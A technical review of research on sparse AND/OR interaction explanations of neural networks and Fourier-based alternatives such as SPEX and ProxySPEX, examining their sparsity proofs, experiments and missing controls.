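In the earlier invented network, variable 1 or 2 is enough to raise the output to 1, and all three variables together add another 2. With g = 0 everywhere, the absolute effects sum to 9. Setting g(S) = 0.5 v(S) puts the whole output into the AND part and lowers the sum to 5. The sum reaches its minimum of 3 with g = −0.5 when variable 1 or 2 is visible but not all three are, +0.5 for the complete input, and 0 otherwise. This leaves only OR{1,2} = 1 and AND{1,2,3} = 2. No g can give a smaller sum, because the effects must add up to the full output of 3.

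To reduce noise, the program may also shift each output slightly before computing the effects. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) allows shifts of up to 4% of the difference between the fully visible and the fully masked output, and Chen and colleagues allow 2%. Zhang and colleagues let the description differ from each output by up to 2% of the average difference, the same number as their threshold for salience. The last step keeps only the effects above the threshold.

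The result can depend heavily on where the search for g starts. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same sentence and network, with different random starting values, and compared the 100 largest AND effects and the 100 largest OR effects from each run. The two runs shared 10.9% of the AND effects and 16.2% of the OR effects for the smaller of two BERT models, and 17.8% and 20.9% for the larger. With ten variables, two random draws of 100 sets from 1,024 would share 9.8% on average, so the lowest of these figures is barely above chance.

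Chen and colleagues attribute this to separate local minima of similar depth, but that can't be quite right. Every effect is a linear function of g, so the sum of absolute effects is convex, and all the minima of a convex function are equally deep and connected. Either many values of g reach the minimum, in which case sparsity does not single out one list of interactions, or the runs stopped before they reached it, in which case the lists still partly depend on the random starting values.

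### How many effects are salient

The widest survey is by Zhang and colleagues. They tested four standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, on one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They tested language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade, public health and monetary policy. Finally, they tested PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional objects made of points, on 100 motorbikes that they divided into nine parts each.

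Ten input variables give about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects, and PointNet's nine give about 1,000. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks. The larger figure is about 4% of 2,000. Larger language models were not clearly more or less sparse than smaller ones, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that sparsity is not a by-product of model size.

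These counts include effects of order 1, which are not joint effects. If ten words in an input each affected the output separately, the input would count as having ten "interactions".

Zhang and colleagues also test how well the 100 largest effects predict the output for every masked version of the input. They add a constant to make up for the average of what they dropped. R², the share of the variation in outputs that the predictions reproduce, is 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across networks. This implies a typical error of between 5% and 6% of the typical variation.

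Choosing the best 100 terms makes any description fit better, but not by this much. In a table of 1,024 normally distributed random numbers, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would capture only about 43% of the variance, so the outputs of these networks have far more structure than chance would give them. However, the networks' result does not separate joint effects from single-variable ones, and a network that mostly added up its inputs would score well too. The group also infers that the network actually uses the patterns in a short list that fits its outputs, and that inference is disputed separately.

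The finding predates this survey. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, the published version of the 2023 work, ranked the AND effects in smaller networks by strength. The networks classified tic-tac-toe positions, phishing websites, handwritten digits, faces and point clouds. In each case a few effects were strong, and the strength of the rest fell roughly exponentially down the ranking. On the handwritten digits, changing the size of the image regions from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels made no clear difference to the sparsity. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on one particular way of dividing the input.

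### The same interactions in other inputs

If a network uses a fixed set of patterns, the same ones should appear in many inputs. Ren and colleagues give an example from PointNet++, a successor of PointNet. The AND effect of the light and the front wheel was positive in all five motorbikes shown, between 1.72 and 1.96. In another five motorbikes, the effect of the front wheel with the back and middle parts of the frame was negative, between −0.84 and −1.23.

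Zhang and colleagues measure this recurrence by building a dictionary of the effects that are most often salient across a set of inputs, then calculating what share of each input's salient effects it contains. For a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses, they used 50 face photographs from CelebA, each divided into nine parts such as the nose, left eye and hair. A dictionary of 100 effects covered an average of 83.0% of the salient effects in each face. For PointNet and the 100 motorbikes, a dictionary of the same size covered 68.7%.

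It is hard to judge how impressive these percentages are. Nine variables form only 45 sets of size one or two, so a dictionary with 100 entries can hold both the AND and the OR effect of every such set. High coverage could mean little more than that most salient effects involve one or two parts. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention testing the dictionary on separate inputs, so it probably includes effects from the same faces used to measure its coverage.

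The test works only when the variables correspond from one input to the next, as noses do in pictures of faces. Most images and sentences lack this correspondence (the seventh patch of one holiday photograph has no counterpart in another), so researchers can't directly check whether an interaction recurs across them.

Ren and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that sparsity implies recurrence, because the total number of patterns in the network would become extremely large if different inputs activated different salient interactions. But their sparsity theorem concerns one input at a time. It allows a network to use 50 patterns on one input and a different 50 on the next, so the case for recurrence depends on the experiments.

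### The same interactions in other networks

Comparing networks is easier, because two language models can process the same sentence with the same words masked. The difficulty is that the extraction might give different lists even for two identical networks. Chen and colleagues therefore extract the interactions of both networks together. Writing I_1 and I_2 for the effects in the two networks, they minimise

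Σ over S of max(|I_1(S)|, |I_2(S)|) + α · Σ over S of (|I_1(S)| + |I_2(S)|)

for the AND and OR effects together, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the first network has an effect of 2 on some set of words. The second network can then have an effect of up to 2 on the same set without increasing the first sum, while an effect of 2 on any other set would normally add to it. Chen and colleagues also make the two networks share most of their g, with only a limited part specific to each.

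Chen and colleagues compared the 50 largest effects in each of two BERT models on one sentence. Extracting the effects separately for each model gave 16 shared effects, and extracting them jointly gave 25. Two random draws of 50 from the 2,048 possible effects would have about one in common, so even the separately extracted lists agree much more than expected by chance. The extra nine come from joint extraction, which rewards agreement. When Chen and colleagues increased α, which weakens the reward, the share of common interactions fell.

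The agreement extended to networks with different designs, such as a ResNet and a VGG that both recognise the handwritten digit 3. It was greater between large language models, such as LLaMA and Aquila-7B, than between the two BERT models. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at discarding wrongly learned interactions and so end up closer to a common set, but they do not test this explanation directly.

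Zhang and colleagues apply the joint method to two newer pairs of models: Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-14B. An AND interaction counts as shared if it is salient in both models and has the same sign in both. Sharing was high in both pairs and highest for interactions of orders 1 and 2. Interactions of orders 8 to 10 were too rare to draw a conclusion.

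The models seem to respond to many of the same word combinations, but the design makes the agreement look larger than it would in an arbitrary comparison. The method rewards sharing, and Zhang and colleagues measure v(S) for a next token that both models rank first. This excludes sentences on which the models disagree about the next word, where their interactions would probably differ most.

### Why the number might have to be small

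Ren and colleagues try to derive sparsity from general conditions on how a network responds to masking. The theorem concerns AND effects only. Write ū(m) for the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of m visible variables. The three conditions are:

1. No AND effect has an order above some number M.
2. The average output never falls as more variables become visible, so ū(m') ≤ ū(m) whenever m' ≤ m.
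3. The average does not fall too fast under masking. For some positive constant p, ū(m') ≥ (m'/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m' ≤ m.

The first condition reflects the view that a rule with very many parts is usually too elaborate to be useful. The second means that a classifier's average confidence should rise as more of the input becomes visible. It allows individual exceptions, because a particular patch may be misleading. In the third, a small p means that the network still works well when parts of the input are missing. When half of the variables are visible, the average is at least half of its full value if p = 1, at least a quarter if p = 2, and possibly as little as a thousandth if p = 10.

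The proof connects these averages to the interactions. Let A_k be the sum of all AND effects of order k. A random selection of m visible variables contains a given set of k variables with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k). By exact matching, each output is the sum of the effects inside the visible set, so

ū(m) = Σ from k = 1 to M of [(m choose k)/(n choose k)] · A_k

The first condition ends the sum at M. Setting m' = 1 in the third gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), and the second keeps ū(m) from going below zero. The totals A_k must therefore produce averages within this range for every m, which limits their size. The theorem expresses each A_k as ū(1) times a polynomial-like expression in n whose leading term grows as n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

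The last step goes from totals to counts. Let η_k be the sum of the order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. It equals 1 or −1 if all the effects have the same sign, and 0 if positive and negative effects cancel completely. Each salient effect contributes at least the threshold τ to the sum of absolute values, so the number R_k of salient effects of order k satisfies

R_k ≤ |A_k| / (τ · |η_k|)

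Cancellation weakens this bound. Fifty effects of +1 and forty of −1 have a total of 10 and absolute values that sum to 90, so η_k is 1/9 and the bound is nine times as large as it would be for the same total without cancellation. With 45 of each sign, the total is zero, so the averages ū(m) do not reflect the 90 effects and the bound gives no limit. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as an extreme case and argue that the interactions remain sparse unless η_k is exponentially small.

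The first condition matters more than one might expect, because the other two allow networks with very large total effects. Suppose a network with ten variables has an average output that rises in steps: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5. It satisfies the second condition, and the third with p = 1.9. Yet the formula for ū(m) implies that its order-5 effects sum to 2,016, about 400 times the full output. The network fails only the first condition, because its order-10 effect is not zero. The theorem allows for such large totals through δ, whose limit depends on a quantity that only has to be nonzero. So n^p alone is not a guaranteed upper bound, and the result is weaker than the statement that "common conditions" make interactions sparse.

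Ren and colleagues do not expect sparsity when the outputs contain random noise or vary periodically with the sum of the inputs. A high-order OR rule, such as "any of these blue patches means sky", also breaks into many AND effects. The most familiar exception is parity. Ren and colleagues trained a small network on the parity of strings of ten binary digits. It classified all 1,000 training strings correctly, but its p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, where the bound is uninformative. They regard parity as untypical of classification tasks.

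### The check with ten variables

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models: OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B from Meta, and Aquila-7B from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They took the inputs from 1,000 sentences in SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages, and used ten meaningful words in each sentence as the variables. They counted an AND effect as salient if it reached 5% of the largest effect in the sentence.

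| Model | Sentences that meet the second condition | Average salient effects in those sentences | Average salient effects in the others | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29.1 | 42.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.7 | 79.7 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.2 | 65.9 | 184.2 |

On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible AND effects are salient, or roughly 3 to 5%. Sentences that fail the second condition have roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as many but are still fairly sparse, so rising confidence is associated with sparsity but not necessary for it. The counts vary widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is about 52, which is larger than the mean, so a few sentences must have far more salient effects than the rest.

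The sentences are also a favourable selection. Ren and colleagues discarded those for which the model predicted a stop word (a common word such as "the" or "a") and those in which unmasking the ten words raised the log-odds by less than 1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B or 3 for Aquila-7B. The remaining predictions clearly depend on the chosen words, and are more likely to meet the second condition than predictions the words hardly affect.

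The evidence for sparsity in this experiment is the low count of effects above τ, and the comparison with the upper bound adds little. By the definition of η_k, dividing |A_k| by |η_k| gives back the sum of the absolute order-k effects. With a network's measured values, the bound therefore only means that the number of effects above τ can't exceed the sum of the absolute effects divided by τ. This is true of any list of numbers, whether or not the network meets the three conditions. The first condition also excludes little here, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which rules out a single effect out of 1,024.

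### The disagreement over the exponent p

Papers from the group have variously given the typical range of p as 0.9 to 1.2, 0.9 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2, and 1.9 to 2.2. The difference matters for the theorem because, with ten variables, n^p is about 8 at p = 0.9 and about 158 at p = 2.2.

The published proof by Ren and colleagues gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5. Its averages, with standard deviations in brackets, are 1.18 (0.22) for OPT-1.3B, 1.18 (0.42) for LLaMA-7B and 1.11 (0.39) for Aquila-7B. The values therefore vary more across sentences than the quoted range suggests. For LLaMA-7B, one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 0.76 to 1.60.

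One cause of the changing figures is an updated list of stop words. A working note in Chinese, left in the paper's figure by accident, records that this update changed the values of p for the final version. The list helps to determine which word the model has to predict, which sentences stay in the sample and which words can serve as variables, so changing it changes the inputs. The paper does not explain the other ranges. They may have similar causes, since p also depends on the model and on the baseline value, but as things stand p is a property of a particular experimental set-up and not a constant of language models.

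### Monotonicity and smoothness

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two. The first is again monotonicity, now in a strict form, so that the average output has to rise with every additional visible variable. The second is smoothness. With v̄(k) for the average output when k variables are visible, it requires

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for every k from 0 to n − 2, where C is a constant. The expression on the left measures how much the gain from one more variable differs from the gain before it. An average that climbs in steps, like 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, has gains that alternate between 1 and 0, and a small C excludes it. The new conditions no longer require high-order effects to vanish, and they no longer involve p. The analysis also includes OR effects, so a rule such as "any blue patch means sky" can count as one interaction.

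The bound on the number of salient effects has a familiar form:

U = B / (η · ε)

Here ε is both the allowed error and the threshold, and η again measures cancellation, this time over all orders together. To find B, one totals the AND effects and the OR effects separately for each order, then adds the absolute values of these totals. B is the smallest value this sum can take when the effects reproduce the average outputs to within ε. It therefore depends only on the n + 1 averages rather than the 2^n individual outputs.

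Zhang and colleagues estimate B numerically rather than deriving a general formula. For each combination of n, C and ε, they draw 10,000 random sequences of averages that satisfy both conditions and compute B for each. The 95th percentile of B is small compared with the 2^(n+1) possible effects. This result is informative about real networks only to the extent that their averages resemble the random sequences, though the researchers chose the range of C to match values they had measured in trained networks.

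The cancellation factor η still has to be measured. For language models, it averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 in 96.6% of samples. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 in 86.9% of samples. At these averages, cancellation multiplies the bound by about 2.7 and 4, respectively. For roughly one image in eight, it multiplies the bound by ten or more. Because η is computed from the extracted interactions, nobody can identify these images before doing the extraction whose result the theorem is supposed to predict.

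Zhang and colleagues report that most inputs meet both conditions. To check this for the image classifiers, they divided each image more coarsely than when they counted salient effects. They merged its 25 blocks into 13 variables and ran all 8,192 masked versions, so in this check no part of the image was visible in every version.

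## The case for Fourier and other descriptions over AND and OR

A critic can accept the Shanghai group's counts and still doubt that AND and OR patterns are special to a network. A table of masked outputs for n input variables is a list of 2^n numbers. AND effects and Fourier coefficients are two coordinate systems for that list, and both reproduce it exactly. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which itself uses AND and OR interactions, describes their effects as components of the output under the Möbius transform. On the critic's view, interactions are real and often sparse, but researchers can use whichever transform is easier to compute or read. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the Fourier transform.

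### How sparsity depends on the terms

The table gives the number of non-zero terms that each description needs for three simple patterns, including the constant term where there is one.

| Pattern | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of k variables | 1 | 2^k − 1 | 2^k |
| OR of m variables | 2^m − 1 | 1 | 2^m |
| Parity of n variables | 2^n | 2^n | 1 |

For the first row, let x_i be −1 if variable i is visible and +1 if it is masked. The AND of k variables is then the product of k factors of the form (1 − x_i)/2. Multiplying this out gives one parity function for each of the 2^k subsets, with coefficients of 1/2^k or −1/2^k. For the second row, an OR of three variables is the sum of the three single-variable terms, minus the three pairwise ANDs, plus the AND of all three to correct for double counting, which makes seven AND terms.

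For parity, let z_i be 1 if variable i is visible and 0 if it is masked. The parity function is the product of the factors (1 − 2z_i), so every set S has an AND effect of (−2)^|S|. With ten variables, there are 1,024 AND effects and the largest is 1,024, although the output is always +1 or −1. Mixing AND and OR terms doesn't help much. Only terms that involve all ten variables contribute to the ten-variable Fourier coefficient, and each contributes 1/1,024 of its size. Parity's coefficient is 1, so the AND and OR effects of order 10 must have a combined absolute size of at least 1,024.

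The difference is smaller when each pattern involves few variables. Fifty AND patterns of up to three variables each can be written with at most 400 Fourier terms, and the same limit applies when converting fifty such Fourier terms to AND terms. With 1,000 input variables, there are about 167 million sets of up to three variables, so either description would count as sparse.

One argument for preferring AND terms starts from what *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) calls a pure interaction, such as the product of two inputs. A good measure should give a value to that pair and to no other set. AND effects do this when the baseline value is zero, while the Fourier description spreads the product over four terms.

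### Searching for AND terms directly

The Berkeley researchers first worked with AND terms. In *Learning to Understand*, they computed every AND effect on inputs with about 20 variables for a tree-based model for breast cancer diagnosis and two versions of BERT, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million possible effects were enough to bring R² close to 1. This is evidence of sparsity from outside the Shanghai group, although a few thousand effects are still too many for anyone to read.

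Kang and colleagues later turned to the Fourier transform because noise defeated the fast search for AND effects in practice.

AND patterns also overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart. If each variable is visible in half of the masks, the AND of five variables has a correlation of 0.70 with the AND of the same five plus a sixth, so a method that fits both to a limited sample can easily pick the wrong one. Any two different parity functions have a correlation of zero under these masks. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, also from Berkeley, notes that the overlap between ANDs rules out the standard methods for recovering sparse signals.

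That paper avoids the problem by choosing each new mask based on earlier outputs. It needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) runs to find s effects of order d or less. But its search discards a group of sets when their effects sum to zero, which would seldom happen in a neural network because its many tiny effects would rarely cancel exactly. The paper tests the method on hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, not on neural networks.

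### How SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients

In SPEX (Spectral Explainer), Kang and colleagues assume that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these involve few variables. Long inputs have too many candidate sets of variables to list, so they choose the masks in a way that lets them identify the important sets from the network's outputs.

The program first draws eight random subsets of the input variables (here, words). For each possible combination of these subsets, it starts from a fully masked input and flips a word between masked and visible each time a chosen subset contains it, which gives 2^8 = 256 masks. A small Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full input contributes to exactly one sum.

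Each word gets a label of eight binary digits, one for each subset, that records which subsets contain it. The coefficient of a set of words goes to the sum whose label is the digit-by-digit parity of the words' labels. With only three subsets, for example, if "never" has the label 011 and "fails" has the label 110, the coefficient of the pair goes to sum 101.

If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient. Such a sum approximates that coefficient but doesn't identify its set, since many sets share the same label. SPEX therefore repeats the 256 masks with the same extra group of words flipped in each. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set shares an odd number of words with the group. For the pair "never" and "fails", flipping "never" alone reverses the sign, while flipping both words leaves it unchanged.

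Flipping one word at a time would identify any set, but an input of 1,000 words would need 1,000 repetitions. SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications, and needs only about 5·log₂(n) groups for n words. It decodes the pattern of signs as a noisy message, with the noise coming from small coefficients in the same sum. The basic decoder is guaranteed to recover the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. Kang and colleagues also use a version that accounts for how certain each sign is and can sometimes correct more errors.

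SPEX does this with three independent draws of the eight subsets, because two large coefficients that fall into the same sum in one draw will usually be in separate sums in another. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the sums in every draw. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX keeps decoding until it finds no new coefficients. The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any mask.

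For an input of 1,000 words, SPEX uses 55 flipped groups plus the unflipped masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, compared with 2^1,000 for full enumeration. SPEX saves nothing on short inputs at this setting. For 14 words, it uses 21,504 masks, which is more than the 16,384 possible versions of the input.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding numbers in a passage. The input variables were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the film reviews and DROP.

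The SPEX paper compares SPEX with three methods that score each variable separately (LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values) and with three that enumerate every set of variables up to a chosen size (Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor). Each method is scored by the R² of its predictions on 10,000 new random masks per input. The table shows some of the averages, with a dash where an enumerating method took too much computation.

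| Data | Input variables | SPEX | Best single-variable method | Best enumerating method | Fourier terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
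| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, most of all on short HotpotQA inputs. SPEX's main advantage over other interaction methods is that it can handle long inputs. Where Faith-Banzhaf can run, it does about as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences.

The scores are less clear evidence of sparsity. For the shortest reviews, SPEX used an average of 37% of all possible coefficients, but many of these may be small because SPEX has no size threshold like the Shanghai group's. For the longest reviews, it found only 82 terms but left 29% of the variation unexplained. The rest could be many small effects or interactions that SPEX failed to decode, so a falling number of terms does not show that the model uses fewer interactions on longer texts.

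R² also depends on which masks it is computed over. Random masks of a 1,000-word review nearly always leave between 450 and 550 words visible, so a high R² is little evidence that the formula is accurate on the intact review. An AND pattern of ten words is active in only one in 1,024 random masks, and a formula could omit it with almost no loss of R². Kang and colleagues partly address this with a second test, which removes from the intact input the variables that each method ranks as most influential. On long inputs, removing the variables chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-variable methods.

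Another check replaced words with synonyms instead of masking them. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to near zero, while replacing only "trolley" had little effect. This supports SPEX's choice of words, but the paper does not report replacing only "pulling" and "lever", so those two might account for the whole change.

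A small Llama model did about as badly on the same puzzle, answering correctly 11.8% of the time, but SPEX found different interactions in it, including one among the words "you haven't yet". The Shanghai group found that language models share more of their interactions, but the design of its comparison favours that result.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy among interactions

Tens of thousands of runs of a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using the fact that when a set of variables has a large Fourier coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too.

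To measure this, they take the k largest coefficients, remove one variable at a time from each coefficient's set, and find the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also among the top k. They then average that share over the k sets. Suppose the top four sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. The first three score 1. The last scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. On 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, the average stayed above 80%.

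A few AND or OR patterns could produce such a hierarchy. An AND of five variables has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, one for every subset of the variables, so whenever a set has a large coefficient, all its subsets do too. A single parity, the simplest function in Fourier terms, has only one nonzero coefficient and therefore no hierarchy. The finding that makes ProxySPEX efficient thus fits the AND-OR view well, although other functions can also have hierarchical coefficients.

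ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, then trains a stand-in model to predict the outputs from the masks. The stand-in consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each new one correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A path through a tree is a list of conditions such as "'never' is visible and 'fails' is masked", so the stand-in is itself a sum of AND-like rules.

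The program then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the original model again. If a tree splits once on a word and predicts a when the word is masked and b when it is visible, the constant is (a + b)/2 and the word's coefficient is (a − b)/2. For larger trees, the program repeats this step from the leaves upwards. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy, and the program can refit them to the original outputs if that improves the predictions.

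Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. They compared it with SPEX and with a LASSO regression that scores each variable separately. ProxySPEX's R² was on average about 15 to 25% higher than LASSO's, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell by less, by a factor of about three for the reviews and five for the photographs, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

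The shortcut fails when there is no hierarchy. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues fitted trees to a sum of ten parities of five variables each, and the fit was poor. A tree splits on one variable at a time, but no single variable in a parity changes the average output, so there is no basis for choosing the first split.

### Comparing the descriptions on the same models

Kang and colleagues observe that a regression on Fourier terms typically predicts masked outputs better than regressions on AND terms when the input is short enough to list all the candidate sets. But they do not report separate scores, and their Faith-Banzhaf baseline penalises large coefficients differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of the choice of terms. With the same limit on set size, AND and Fourier terms can express the same functions, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the fitting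 method penalises or weights the terms.

AND terms worked better for at least one purpose in a larger comparison. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, by researchers at LMU Munich and elsewhere, introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to a network's outputs on masked inputs. It then calculates interaction values from the trees' AND effects. The computation for ProxySPEX's Fourier step can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d, whereas ProxySHAP's computation for each interaction grows only in proportion to the size of the trees. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated Shapley and Banzhaf interactions with lower error than ProxySPEX. It also gave better explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Both methods analyse trees in place of the network, so these results are about estimation and do not show that networks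 themselves work with AND patterns.

The two descriptions are also easy to combine. Kang and colleagues point out that AND effects can follow from the Fourier fit, by the formula

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over all K that contain S of F(K)

In the earlier three-variable example, the Fourier coefficients of {1,2} and {1,2,3} are 0 and −1/4, so the AND effect of {1,2} is 4 × (0 − 1/4) = −1, as before. The factor (−2)^|S| magnifies errors in the coefficients, by a factor of 32 for a set of five variables. But the fit has already set most coefficients to zero, which removes much of the noise before the conversion. Butler and colleagues derive a similar formula for OR effects, and they convert to AND terms when they look for groups of training images that jointly affect a classifier. They use the Fourier transform to find interactions, which people can then read in another form.

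### Predicting outputs or finding encoded concepts

The Berkeley group's claims are mostly about prediction. In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately a method predicts the model's output on unseen masks. The ProxySPEX paper presents its results as showing which combinations of inputs matter, and leaves the question of how the model computes with them to research on the network's internal parts. Kang and colleagues warn users not to over-interpret the results, though they also describe one interaction between image patches as a sign that a model understands how a dog and a ball are related.

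In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade SPEX, which Yu helped develop, on five criteria. They judge that it partly meets three and does not address the other two: whether different users would understand the results in the same way, and whether the results have led to new findings that later tests confirmed. One reason is that researchers find complex interactions between words hard to interpret.

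The Shanghai group also claims that the network encodes the AND and OR patterns as concepts or basic steps of inference. Accurate predictions of the network's outputs on masked inputs cannot establish this, because Fourier terms can give the same predictions.

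## Does a sparse description show what the network computes?

Because AND and OR patterns can exactly match any table of masked outputs, Li and Zhang proposed judging them instead by whether only a few have salient effects, whether the same ones recur across inputs and networks, and whether each pushes the output in the same direction wherever it occurs. Even if the patterns meet all these criteria, the network may still not use them to compute its answers.

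### How much of the sparsity comes from the fit

With ten input variables, the fit adjusts 2,046 AND and OR effects to match only 1,024 outputs. It minimises the sum of the effects' absolute values, an objective that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they designed to encourage sparsity. Linear optimisation problems of this kind have at least one best solution with no more non-zero values than constraints. The fit can therefore set about half of the effects to zero for any table of outputs, including a random one.

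The results for trained networks go far beyond that. The group counts between about 10 and 80 salient effects per input, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), which also uses AND and OR interactions, typically finds no more than 50. The freedom to choose which effects to keep also cannot explain why 100 of them reproduce the outputs so well. There are about 10^172 ways to choose 100 effects from 2,046. If the outputs were independent, normally distributed random numbers, a given choice would have a probability below 1 in 10^177 of explaining at least 70% of their variance. Even the best choice would almost certainly explain less than 70%, but Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.997.

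This rules out chance, but a smooth function can also look sparse. Suppose that each additional visible variable closes a tenth of the gap between a network's current output and 1. With m visible variables, whichever they are, the output is

v = 1 − 0.9^m

This network has no rule about any particular pair or triple. OR effects alone describe it exactly, with 0.039 for each single variable, 0.0043 for each pair, 0.0005 for each triple and less for larger sets. All are positive and add up to the full output of 0.65, so no fit can have a smaller total. At a threshold of 2% of the full output, only the ten single-variable effects are salient, out of 2,046. Those ten, the 45 pair effects and a constant reproduce the outputs with an R² of 0.99. A simple count with diminishing returns therefore does well on both of the group's main measures.

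The example also matters for the choice of threshold, because effects below the threshold need not be zero. None of the OR effects in the example is zero, and the 45 pair effects, which all fall below the threshold, make up about 30% of the full output. In their sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues argue that most effects below the threshold are exactly zero, because it would be an unlikely coincidence for so many additions and subtractions to end in a tiny non-zero number, but in a smooth function such a result is not a coincidence.

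Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, which requires sensible answers on partly hidden inputs, and not to the network's architecture. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that such patterns may emerge in other kinds of black-box system. Both groups present this generality as a strength, but a critic can argue that if almost any function that responds smoothly to masking has a sparse description, sparsity is weak evidence about how a particular network works.

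### Controls for sparsity

Three comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Applying the method to an untrained network would show what it finds before the network has learned anything. Shuffling the outputs among the masks would keep the numbers but destroy their structure. Fitting a model with only a constant, ten single-variable terms and 45 pair terms (56 coefficients) would show how good a fit is possible without larger patterns. Zhang and colleagues' description of their 100-term test includes none of these comparisons.

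The Berkeley group's results suggest that the plain model could be competitive on short film reviews, where even scoring each word separately worked fairly well. It would probably do worse on HotpotQA, where those separate scores fitted poorly.

*Break It Down* (2023) uses randomly initialised models as a control for a different interpretability method, which looks for subnetworks that carry out part of a task by training a mask that selects some of a network's weights. The paper includes this control because earlier work had found that masks trained on random networks have surprising properties. If the method gave the same results on random models, the subnetworks' behaviour would not be evidence about what the original model had learned.

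The Shanghai group already has most of the data it needs for such a control. In their study of training, Ren and colleagues extract interactions from networks before training and find mostly middle orders. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes these interactions to noise in the untrained network's outputs, and Cheng and colleagues model their effects as normally distributed. If that is right, an untrained network should have no short list of dominant effects, and the control would support the group. But the plots by Ren and colleagues show the relative strength of each order, not the number of salient effects. Counting those effects for 50 inputs would take about half an hour, since Ren and colleagues report that extracting all the interactions for one input takes 35 to 40 seconds.

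As a control, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, compared white noise with ordinary images as inputs and found far fewer salient patterns for the white noise. They take this as support for treating a loss of patterns as a loss of information. Since the meaningless input had the lower count, a low count alone is not a sign of meaningful patterns.

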